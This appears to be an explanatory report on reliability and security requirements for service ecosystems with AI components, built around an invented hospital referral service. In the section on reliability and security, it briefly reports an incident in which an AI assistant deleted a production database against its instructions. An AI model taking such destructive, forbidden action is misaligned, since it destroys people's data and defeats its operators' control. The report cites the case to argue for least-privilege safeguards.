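# Reliability and security requirements for digital ecosystems that depend on AI components

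## Digital ecosystems, AI components and what can be required of them

A digital ecosystem is a set of interdependent software services owned by several organisations. Card payments and the exchange of patient records between hospitals both run on such ecosystems. A growing share of these services contain AI components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the prompts, data and tools that the model uses. Setting reliability and security requirements for an ecosystem means stating what each service must do, under which conditions, how often it may fail and what outsiders must not be able to make it do. It also means deciding in advance what evidence would show that the requirements are met. Engineers have set such requirements for ordinary software for decades, and much of their method carries over, though AI components make it harder to apply in a few places.

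*Service Ecosystem Evolution* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have not agreed on one meaning of the term. Schmitt (2026), in *Digital Ecosystems*, counts people and devices as members alongside services, and separates ecosystems in general from the special case in which one firm's platform sits at the centre. Catena-X, a data network in which car makers and their suppliers share data while each keeps custody of its own, has no such centre. Ownership matters most to anyone who writes requirements, because a hospital, for example, can order its own staff to fix a program but has to negotiate with an insurer or a model supplier.

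### An invented referral service

A hypothetical hospital network handles 10,000 referrals a day, each in five steps. A letter reader extracts the patient's details and symptoms from the family doctor's letter. A guideline search finds the relevant clinical guidance, and an urgency classifier sorts the case. A booking agent then chooses an appointment and enters it in the hospital's calendar. Finally, an approval agent belonging to the patient's insurer decides whether the insurer will pay.

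The letter reader, the booking agent and the insurer's agent all use the same hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers. They call it over the internet through the same open-source gateway, a program that passes requests to the model and returns the replies. The five steps therefore depend on the hospital, the insurer, the model's supplier and the gateway's maintainers, and none of them controls the whole process.

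Two of the steps are AI agents, which choose and carry out actions through software tools. The letter reader only returns text, so a mistake in it does no harm until something else acts on it, whereas the booking agent changes the calendar itself. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses this connection between model outputs and working software and warns that an agent may take harmful actions even when nobody attacks it.

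Four properties of the service are easily confused, among them reliability and availability. Reliability is the probability that the service performs a stated function, without unacceptable side effects, for a stated time under stated conditions. For the booking agent, this could be the probability that it gives urgent patients a slot within the required time, all day under normal load, without cancelling anyone else's appointment. Availability is only the share of time in which a service responds. At 99.9% availability, the gateway fails to respond for about 43 minutes in thirty days. An agent can be fully available but unreliable if it answers every request immediately but books the wrong clinic.

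Security is the ability to protect data and functions from people who try to steal, alter, misuse or block them. For the network, this includes preventing outsiders from reading the letters or making the booking agent cancel appointments. Resilience is the ability to maintain essential service during a failure and recover afterwards. For example, clerks might book urgent cases by telephone while the hosted model is down and clear the backlog later. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats resilience as part of security, which also includes measures to avoid attacks and protect against them. But a hospital also has to recover from accidental failures, which is a good reason to write separate requirements for security and resilience.

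### Why AI components are hard to specify

An engineer can usually read ordinary code, get the same result by running it twice, list the inputs it accepts and freeze the version in use, but each of these is doubtful with an AI component.

A language model can return different outputs for identical requests. It builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally with some randomness in the choice, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and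 eight as "New York City". They diverged because the load on the server varied. Load affects how many requests a chip processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding error. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses.

He then rewrote the arithmetic so that load no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new arithmetic was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. Customers of a hosted model can seldom choose slower replies in exchange for identical ones. Hosted services do not guarantee identical outputs, according to *GYROval* (2026), and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites documentation from the developer DeepSeek stating that the temperature setting has no effect on its reasoning model.

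A difference such as Queens versus New York City hardly matters in itself, but in an agent each choice feeds the next, so the variation can reach the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. It scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose a good deal. The evidence is narrow, with only two benchmarks and just 26 usable tasks in the customer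 service one, but it is a good reason not to infer reliability from a success rate.

No one can learn what a model will do by reading its files, either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute this to training, which shapes behaviour experimentally from examples and does not give engineers the understanding they normally rely on in critical systems. If an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can still test the model, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone too weak to support claims about very rare failures, such as fewer than one in a billion demands. They propose placing little trust in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler programs that engineers can verify in the usual way. In the referral service, "never double-book an operating theatre" is therefore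 a requirement for the calendar software, because the booking agent can only be required to keep its failure rate below a limit.

A web form can require a date in one box, but the letter reader has to accept whatever a doctor writes. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, the models differed widely in how much their performance fell. Most of them coped well with the broken tools and error messages that the researchers introduced, so an agent may recover from a crashed database but fail when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Open-ended input also lets in hostile text. In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that an AI component reads, and the component follows them.

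Finally, the supplier can change the component remotely. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributed a month of complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes it had made (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut delays. On March 26 it released a memory-saving feature with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added an instruction to write more briefly, after weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. One test in a later, wider set showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

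This is silent degradation, in which outputs get worse while every routine health check still passes. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected, because all three faults lay in the settings, memory handling and prompts around the models. A requirement that covered only the model would have missed all three changes, which is a good reason to count prompts, data and tools as parts of the AI component.

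### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim has meaning only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. "The booking agent is 98% reliable" includes none of these, so nobody could check it.

The definition of failure has to cover how the system works as well as its output. An agent that opens records without permission has failed, even if it then books the right slot. By contrast, Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks grounds for an answer and passes the case to a person. That rule is sensible, but under it a letter-reading system that sent every letter to a clerk would never fail. Any requirement that uses the rule therefore needs a limit on referrals to staff.

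Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between faults, errors and failures, as older engineering practice does. A fault is a cause, such as a badly worded prompt; an error is a wrong value inside the system, such as a misread date of birth; a failure is a departure from the behaviour that people specified or expect. A check between the letter reader and the booking agent may catch the error before it causes a failure. A system can also fail when no part is broken. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it.

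The operating envelope specifies the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers, including any attacks the system must withstand. A claim about typed letters in English does not cover handwritten ones. Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident records afterwards. When someone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a policy, the evidence for the affected parts expires and they need new tests. Each of Anthropic's three changes would therefore have invalidated part of a customer's evidence, whether or not the customer knew about the change.

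Pan and colleagues specify the three parts for self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define failure as a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash. Their evidence consists of 479 reported events and the miles driven. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove far more miles, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles against Zoox's 0.593. Once the analysis allowed for how unevenly the events were scattered, the apparent decline in Waymo's rate of about 2% a month could not be distinguished from no change. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses cases in which a car behaves dangerously but no one takes over.

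### From a wish to a requirement

Suppose the hospital's managers ask that the assistant "must be accurate". Accuracy depends on the mix of cases tested, which this request leaves unstated. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One competent tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to every three dogs, accuracy would be 90.7%.

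The letter reader has the same problem. Suppose it reads 99% of typed letters correctly and 90% of handwritten ones. If a fifth of the 10,000 daily letters are handwritten, it misreads 280 a day. If new clinics join and the handwritten share rises to two fifths, it misreads 460 a day, even though the software is unchanged. The requirement should therefore state the expected mix of typed and handwritten letters.

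A format from software architecture helps with the rest. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) applies it to trained models and *AgentArcEval* (2025) to agents. It breaks a requirement into six parts, so that two people who test it should reach the same verdict. With invented figures, the managers' wish might become:

| Part | Requirement for the letter reader |
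|---|---|
| Source | Family doctors who refer patients to the network |
| Stimulus | A referral letter in English, typed or handwritten |
| Environment | A working day with up to 10,000 letters, at most a fifth of them handwritten |
| Artefact | The letter reader with its present model, prompt and gateway version |
| Response | A record of the patient, the complaint and any warning symptoms, or a transfer to a clerk |
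| Measure | At least 99% of letters lead to a correct record or a transfer; at most 5% lead to a transfer |

The reader now misreads 280 letters a day, and the requirement allows only 100 misreadings. It must therefore transfer at least 180 of the 280 to clerks, within a total of 500 transfers. It is unclear whether the reader can identify the letters it misreads. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence. On the general assistance benchmark, the ratings had not become better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they had become worse.

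The measure still gives a misspelt street the same weight as a misidentified patient. Serious errors need a separate, stricter limit. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The limit should also depend on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. In the referral service, one failure in ten would mean 1,000 bad bookings a day if nobody checked them first.

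Requirements for an AI component can cover more than accuracy. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) defines monitorability, a component's ability to produce data that lets operators notice a decline and act, and replaceability, the ability to swap it for another with the same purpose. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds agreements between data producers and users on the data's format, meaning and quality. A hospital that cannot inspect its supplier's model can still require all of these by contract.

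### Where reliability and security meet

Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, while Pan and colleagues include hostile conditions in the operating envelope and count unauthorised actions as reliability failures. The narrower view is cleaner for a single experiment, but the wider one is more useful in a working ecosystem because the same control often serves both reliability and security.

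Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. No attacker was involved, but the remedy is a standard security principle, least privilege, which gives each component only the access its current task needs. If an assistant's credentials do not allow deletion, it cannot delete the database by mistake, and an intruder who takes control of it cannot use it to delete the database either. Pan and colleagues state the general rule that instructions may guide an agent, but something outside the agent must enforce its limits.

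The two can also conflict. Suppose the hospital puts an independent check in front of the booking agent to stop suspicious changes to the calendar, and the check wrongly holds 1% of bookings. Each day, 100 patients' appointments would then wait for a clerk, and at six minutes each, the clerks would spend ten hours on false alarms. Looser rules would shorten the queue but let more harmful actions through. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the burden of false alarms and the dangerous actions missed. NIST cautions that such an analysis can show the size of a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the choice depends on what the people concerned value.

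The conflict between availability and protection is sharpest when the check itself breaks down. The hospital could keep the service available by letting bookings through unchecked, which removes the protection, or it could stop bookings and make patients wait. It could instead send bookings to clerks until the check is working again, but referrals arrive at an average of more than 400 an hour, so it would have to decide beforehand which patients the clerks should book first.

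## Mapping what depends on what

The requirement for the letter reader refers to "its present model, prompt and gateway version", so the hospital needs a dependency map that records what those are and who can change them. The guidance *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies, defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component needs another to operate.

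The hospital can begin by following one referral from the doctor's letter to the insurer's reply and listing everything it passes through, including programs, models, prompts, datasets and outside services. It then names each item's supplier, and that supplier's own suppliers, as far down as it can find out. CISA asks for both direct and indirect dependencies, and wants authors to mark each gap as unknown or withheld. The distinction is useful because the hospital can negotiate for information that a supplier is withholding. The hospital also notes who can change each item and whether they must give notice. Finally, it sorts the list by item instead of by step to find shared dependencies, which are the items that appear under several steps.

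### The hospital's map

In the invented referral service, the guideline search uses an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings, and an index, which stores the numbers for every passage of guidance. The hospital downloaded the embedding model and runs its own copy. It trained the urgency classifier itself, on past referrals.

| Step | Run by | Relies on | Who else can change it |
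|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reader | Hospital | **Hosted model**, **gateway**, hospital's prompt | Model's supplier, gateway's maintainers |
| Guideline search | Hospital | Embedding model, index, published guidelines | Publishers of the guidelines |
| Urgency classifier | Hospital | Hospital's own model, letter reader's record | Anyone who can change the letter reader |
| Booking agent | Hospital | **Hosted model**, **gateway**, calendar software | Model's supplier, gateway's maintainers, calendar's supplier |
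| Approval agent | Insurer | **Hosted model**, **gateway**, insurer's payment rules | Insurer, model's supplier, gateway's maintainers |

Every referral goes through all five steps, so if the shared model or gateway stops, all 10,000 referrals a day stop too. One update by the model's supplier can change how the hospital reads letters, how it books appointments and how the insurer approves payment, all on the same day. The insurer uses the same model as the hospital, so its approval may repeat the model's earlier mistake instead of catching it.

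The hospital could not fill in the last row by itself. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each organisation in such a chain can generally see and control only the parts it manages. Unless the insurer discloses which model it uses, the hospital will find that two steps use the shared model but miss that the third does too. The hospital should also ask whether the insurer sends requests through the same running copy of the gateway or a separate one. If the copies are separate, the insurer can keep working when the hospital's copy crashes, but a faulty new release can still break both.

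### How far down the dependencies go

The hospital's map stops at the gateway and the model, but both depend on more software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much. The researchers listed the functions that an AI system needs, from collecting data to monitoring the finished service. They used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each function, then kept only those with a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, documenting their use in production. This left 48 projects.

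They then traced dependencies with package managers, the programs that fetch and install the software that other software needs. The 48 projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Following each package's own dependencies to the end produced 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they bring in add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. Most of the projects' code, 51 million lines, belongs to general infrastructure such as logging and monitoring. A weakness there can reach every layer of a system, as the compromise of the open-source gateway LiteLLM showed in early 2026.

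These figures both overstate and understate what a hospital depends on. They include software for training a model, which a hospital that rents one does not install, although its supplier has to run something similar. But Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies for C and C++ components, and left out anything a program loads only when it runs, such as graphics drivers. Their count also measures size rather than risk, since it does not separate code that runs from code that only sits on the disk. Nobody could map 11,508 packages by hand, so software has to list the lower layers, which leaves staff free to work on the upper ones.

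### Four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the tools for managing ordinary software fall short for AI in four areas: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability. They support this with examples but did not measure the gaps in the 48 projects they studied.

Verifiability means that a buyer can check that a model is what its maker claims. An outsider can sometimes check an ordinary program by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two files' hashes (short fingerprints computed from their contents). Training a model twice produces two different files, so different hashes are not evidence of tampering. If a model's hash matches the published one, the buyer knows only that the file is the one its maker published. If an attacker had taken over the training computers, the sabotaged file would still carry a valid hash and signature. Cesarano and Monperrus propose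 ordinary checks for the repeatable steps, such as cleaning data and converting formats, so that only training needs special measures.

Versioning means being able to lock a working combination of parts and return to it later. It is weakest for hosted models, which the supplier can change at will. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Some suppliers offer dated versions, which customers can use only until the supplier withdraws them, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far when they say that customers cannot go back because they have no way to select a version.

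Observability lets staff detect a change in behaviour through monitoring and find its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a search service whose answers get worse after three changes in two weeks: a new embedding model, a stricter filter and an edited prompt. This is silent degradation, because response times and error rates remain normal, and nobody can tell which change caused it. They recommend tagging every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index, filter and settings that produced it.

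Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything that others have made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software recorded which models had been trained on it. These records are hard to keep because one model can be derived from several others, and suppliers have commercial and legal reasons not to name them. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that confirm particular facts about a model's origins without revealing the rest.

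The hospital can do most of the tagging itself and keep old copies of its own prompts and indexes, but it needs the supplier's help to verify or trace the hosted model.

### Couplings that no file declares

Even a complete list of packages leaves out some dependencies. A package manager reads a file where programmers list the packages they need and the versions they accept, and it rejects combinations that break those rules. It cannot detect what Cesarano and Monperrus call a behavioural coupling, where one part works properly only while another keeps behaving in a certain way, and nobody has recorded this in a form that software can check.

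The guideline search depends on its embedding model. The index stores guidelines as lists of numbers produced by that model, and each query has to go through the same model for the comparison to be meaningful. Suppose the hospital installs a new embedding model and keeps the old index. If the new model produces lists of a different length, the search will probably stop with an error and someone will notice. If the lists are the same length, the search will keep running and return guidance for the wrong conditions.

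A program can also depend on another component's output format. Suppose the letter reader leaves the "warning symptoms" box empty when a letter mentions none, and the urgency classifier treats any text in that box as a warning. After an update, the hosted model starts writing "none reported" instead. A doctor would consider both versions correct, but the classifier now marks every referral as urgent.

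Package tools miss these faults because they track packages, whereas an index is data, a prompt is plain text and a hosted model is only an internet address. Even a version number would not show whether a new model will behave like the old one on the hospital's letters.

Programmers use lockfiles, which fix the exact version of every package in a program. Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent that also covers models, prompts, indexes and settings and records which of them belong together. Software could then block the old index from being used with the new embedding model. This kind of lockfile could not prevent the "none reported" fault if the supplier changed the hosted model under the same name, because the hospital has no copy to lock. In the meantime, the hospital can give each known coupling its own line in the map and find others by asking what would break if it replaced each item.

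### Bills of materials for AI

Suppliers could provide much of the map as bills of materials. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a program and the parts inside those parts. CISA's guidance, published in July 2026, replaced a US baseline from 2021 and raised the number of basic data fields from seven to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. These include each part's name, version, producer, licence and hash. The fields also apply to AI software, but CISA added none specifically for AI.

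In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what a bill of materials for AI should contain in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Its fields cover the bill itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. A model's entry includes its known limitations and any earlier model it came from, and a dataset's entry includes its origin and whether it contains sensitive data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that datasets need their own entries because poisoned or unrepresentative data can create weaknesses that analysis of software dependencies alone will not find. Neither CISA's guidance nor the G7's creates a legal duty, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a software bill of materials for products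 with digital elements.

CISA names two formats in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how an open-source community built the SPDX specification for AI. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) standardizes CycloneDX 1.7, which covers machine learning models and services as well as ordinary software. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces version 2.0 for autumn 2026. That version is meant to record data flows, the tools an agent may call, the points where the agent needs human approval and what the agent actually does.

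An AI bill of materials can have every required field and still leave out important information about the model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. An automatic tool scored each bill out of 100, mainly by how many fields it could fill. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had all the required fields, but these include items such as the bill's own serial number. The section covering matters such as training data, limitations and ethics was on average about 20% complete, and only 38,542 bills (39%) named any dataset. The tool checks whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true, and some fields may be blank because the tool failed to find the information.

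These were public models with files to inspect. Under the G7 guidance, anyone writing a bill for a hosted model without access to its file should enter the hash as "unknown", and should also enter the version as "unknown" if the producer gives none. A bill could therefore follow the guidance without identifying which model reads the letters. CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that a new bill for each change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. It suggests checking for unlisted parts with tools that analyse program files, but the hospital has no such files for the hosted model.

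The G7 group also considered a field for how far a system makes its own decisions, but left it out. The letter reader and the booking agent could therefore have the same entry for their model, although only the booking agent can cancel an appointment. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, calls such a bill a "mapping" of the supply chain, but each bill covers only one system. The hospital's and the insurer's bills could both list the gateway, and nobody would know that they shared it until someone compared the two.

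### Examining the parts together

Even with a complete map, the hospital would not know how the parts behave in combination. Neumann and Singh argue that evaluators mostly either test a model or another component in isolation, or test the finished application from outside. Testing a component in isolation misses what the surrounding parts do to its inputs and outputs, while testing from outside may reveal a fault but seldom its cause. They want evaluators to study the "cascade" as well, their word for all the effects that build up as components act on one another's outputs, even when no component has failed.

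They illustrate this with an imagined support chatbot at a company. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. A remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report, although each component did roughly what its makers intended. The "none reported" fault has the same structure. The letter reader would pass a test on its own, and so would the classifier if the testers used old records. Only a test that ran the two together with the new model would reveal the problem.

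Neumann and Singh also conclude that open models would only partly solve this, because access to a model's files helps with that model but leaves the filters, prompts and connecting programs around it hidden. They call for methods that follow data through the points where components meet, try different configurations and check whether safety measures still work there. They also warn that publishing details such as safety prompts could help attackers.

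Their paper illustrates its argument with examples but contains no experiment, so it does not establish how often interactions cause harm that other tests miss. Testing interactions also takes a lot of work, since even two versions of each of the hospital's five steps make 32 combinations. The map helps to narrow these down. When the model's supplier announces an update, all five steps need new tests, because three call the model and the other two use the letter reader's output. When the insurer edits its payment rules, the hospital can begin with the approval step.

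This works only while the connections stay the same. Neumann and Singh note that an agent may find and select services while it works, so the chain may differ from one task to the next. The hospital can map the booking agent's tools beforehand if it gives the agent a fixed list. If the agent finds its own tools, the hospital can complete the map only afterwards, from a log of what the agent used.

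## Ranking the failures that matter most

Every item on the hospital's map can fail in several ways, and staff do not have time to guard against all of them equally. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide where to start. A team goes through a process before anything has gone wrong and writes down how each part could fail, why, and what would follow. The method is common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

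### How the analysis works

Quality Digest (2020) describes seven steps from a handbook that American and German car industry associations published in 2019. For the letter reader, they would go roughly like this:

1. The team sets the scope, for example everything between the doctor's letter and the booking.
2. It breaks the process into steps and lists what each one relies on, which the dependency map already does.
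3. It writes down each step's function as a verb and an object, such as "extract warning symptoms".
4. It negates the function to get the failure mode, "does not extract warning symptoms". It then looks forward to the effect (an urgent patient waits in the routine queue) and back to the cause (the supplier updated the model).
5. It lists the controls that already prevent or detect the failure, and rates how severe the failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect.
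6. It chooses improvements and rates the failure again.
7. It files the record, and reopens it whenever something in the process changes.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by adding failures that a car part does not have. For example, an agent may hold too many permissions or lose details when it summarises a case for another agent. For each failure, they list signals that would reveal it. The hospital could catch a decline in the letter reader by regularly testing it on letters whose correct records staff already know.

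*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that FMEA normally examines one component or function at a time. A team can therefore overlook a failure that arises between two working components, so the hospital should analyse each connection on its map as well as each step. The "none reported" fault would then appear as a failure of the connection between the letter reader and the urgency classifier.

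A team can also miss common failures. Two teams at English teaching hospitals analysed how staff give two antibiotics, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares their results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Twenty-two reports is a small sample, and staff do not report everything, so the teams' estimates of frequency may have been more accurate. Even so, a team that relies only on its own experience will miss some failures, and incident records can reveal some of them.

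### Why multiplied scores mislead

In traditional FMEA, the team scores each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". The 2019 car industry handbook dropped this method, but it is still used in health care, for example in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*.

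Suppose the letter reader sometimes misspells street names. The hospital scores this failure 3 for severity, 10 for probability and, because nobody checks the spelling, 10 for detection. These multiply to 300. Missing a warning symptom scores 10, 4 and 7, which multiply to 280, so the hospital would fix the spelling first.

The arithmetic fails because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues describe several objections by Bowles, an earlier critic of the method. In one, two failures both score 192, the first with a severity of 3 and the second with a severity of 8. If each becomes one point more severe, the first rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the same increase in severity adds more to the score of the milder failure. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur.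 Quite different failures therefore share a score. For example, 24 combinations all give 72.

The car handbook now uses a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. That order suits a factory, where engineers can often redesign a part so that the failure cannot happen. In one example from Quality Digest, a worker had to position a metal part by hand before drilling it. Engineers wired the holder so that the drill would not start if the part was crooked, but the positioning error kept its high priority because the worker could still make it. The hospital, however, cannot stop its supplier from changing the hosted model, so noticing a bad change quickly may be its main defence.

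### A rule for the hospital

Multiplication works for real quantities, such as patients and days. The hospital can therefore estimate:

referrals affected per year = events per year × referrals per day × share of referrals affected × days until someone stops the failure

The formula covers likelihood, reach and time to detection, and doubling any of these doubles the result. It also includes repair time where repair is slow. It leaves out severity and reversibility because they have no natural unit. The hospital sorts failures by severity first. Within each severity level, it lists failures whose effects staff cannot undo before the rest, then sorts by the number of referrals affected.

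*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity levels from a US military safety standard, and the hospital can borrow them. In the hospital's version, a catastrophic failure could kill or permanently harm a patient, a critical one could cause a harmful delay, a marginal one causes inconvenience, and a negligible one only creates extra work.

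Severity is the first criterion for ranking failures because averages hide the worst cases. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A short record may contain none of the catastrophic failures, in which case the average would understate the risk.

Sorting failures by severity also saves staff time. Boston and colleagues tested their method on an early auditing system with known defects, which processed 120 synthetic bundles of documents in 220 runs. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. The researchers had planted errors in some bundles, but their monitors could not tell those bundles from clean ones because faulty connections between the system's stages hid the errors. This was one synthetic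 test, but it suggests that the hospital should repair faulty connections before it trusts any estimate of how often the letter reader itself makes mistakes.

### What failed in 150 incidents

To use the formula, the hospital needs to know what tends to fail and how long people take to notice. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI or machine learning components. They took 97 from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects. The other 53 were anonymised company reports collected between January 2024 and December 2025.

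Each incident had to involve at least two interacting components and have a documented cause. It also had to visibly affect users or trigger an alert to an on-call engineer. Paul and Nandy left out failures with outside causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made them worse. Two researchers separately coded every incident for where it began, how it spread, how people detected it and how long detection took. They then grouped the codes into 23 failure modes in five categories. Their agreement reached 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is high, but they measured it after two rounds of resolving disagreements.

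| Category | What goes wrong | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The system finds the wrong documents | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched search index (10.7%) |
| Generation | The model writes bad output | 31 | 20.7% | Invented content when the documents are poor (8.0%) |
| Tool | An outside program is slow or has changed | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holding up other work (6.7%) |
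| Orchestration | The program that coordinates the steps fails | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or deadlock (6.0%) |
| Integration | Data changes form between components | 24 | 16.0% | Errors in converting data types (5.3%) |

In eight of the ten incidents with a slow tool, the whole system's throughput fell by 60–80% within minutes. In another incident, a program kept retrying after a malformed reply and spent $2,400 on model calls over a weekend.

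The order of the categories is uncertain because only seven incidents separate retrieval from generation. The company reports came from a few organisations, and the public ones disproportionately involve two toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Developers often use both to build search systems, which may be why retrieval comes first. The 150 incidents exclude most failures with outside causes, such as an outage at the model's supplier. This omission matters even more to the hospital, because such an outage would stop all five steps.

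### Silent degradation

Paul and Nandy found silent degradation in 51% of the incidents, spread across the categories. It took 4.2 days on average to detect, while crashes took 12 minutes. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, but the system kept using the old model for queries. The hospital's guideline search could have the same fault. The company's system still returned the usual number of documents, so most health checks would have missed the problem. For nine days, the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text, until a user complained.

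At 10,000 referrals a day, about 42,000 referrals arrive in the 4.2 days it takes to detect silent degradation, and about 83 arrive in the 12 minutes it takes to detect a crash. If silent degradation spoils 5% of referrals, it affects 2,100 patients before anyone notices, compared with about 83 for a crash that stops everything. Even a silent fault that spoiled only one referral in 500 would affect about as many patients as the crash.

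A crash still has to be repaired after it is detected. An outage of about five hours would hold up 2,100 referrals, and some outages last that long. But the hospital knows which referrals are waiting and can process them afterwards. After silent degradation, staff must first work out which 2,100 of the 42,000 referrals went wrong, and by then some patients may have waited too long.

The 4.2-day figure is uncertain and may well be too low. A few very long cases could have raised the average, but the study could only include faults that someone eventually found. Faults in hosted models can also take longer to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and the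 company opened an investigation only in late August. In the similar case of spring 2026, each change affected different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so the complaints did not resemble one another. A fault that spoiled 5% of the hospital's referrals would affect 10,500 patients if the hospital took three weeks to notice it, compared with 500 if it took one day.

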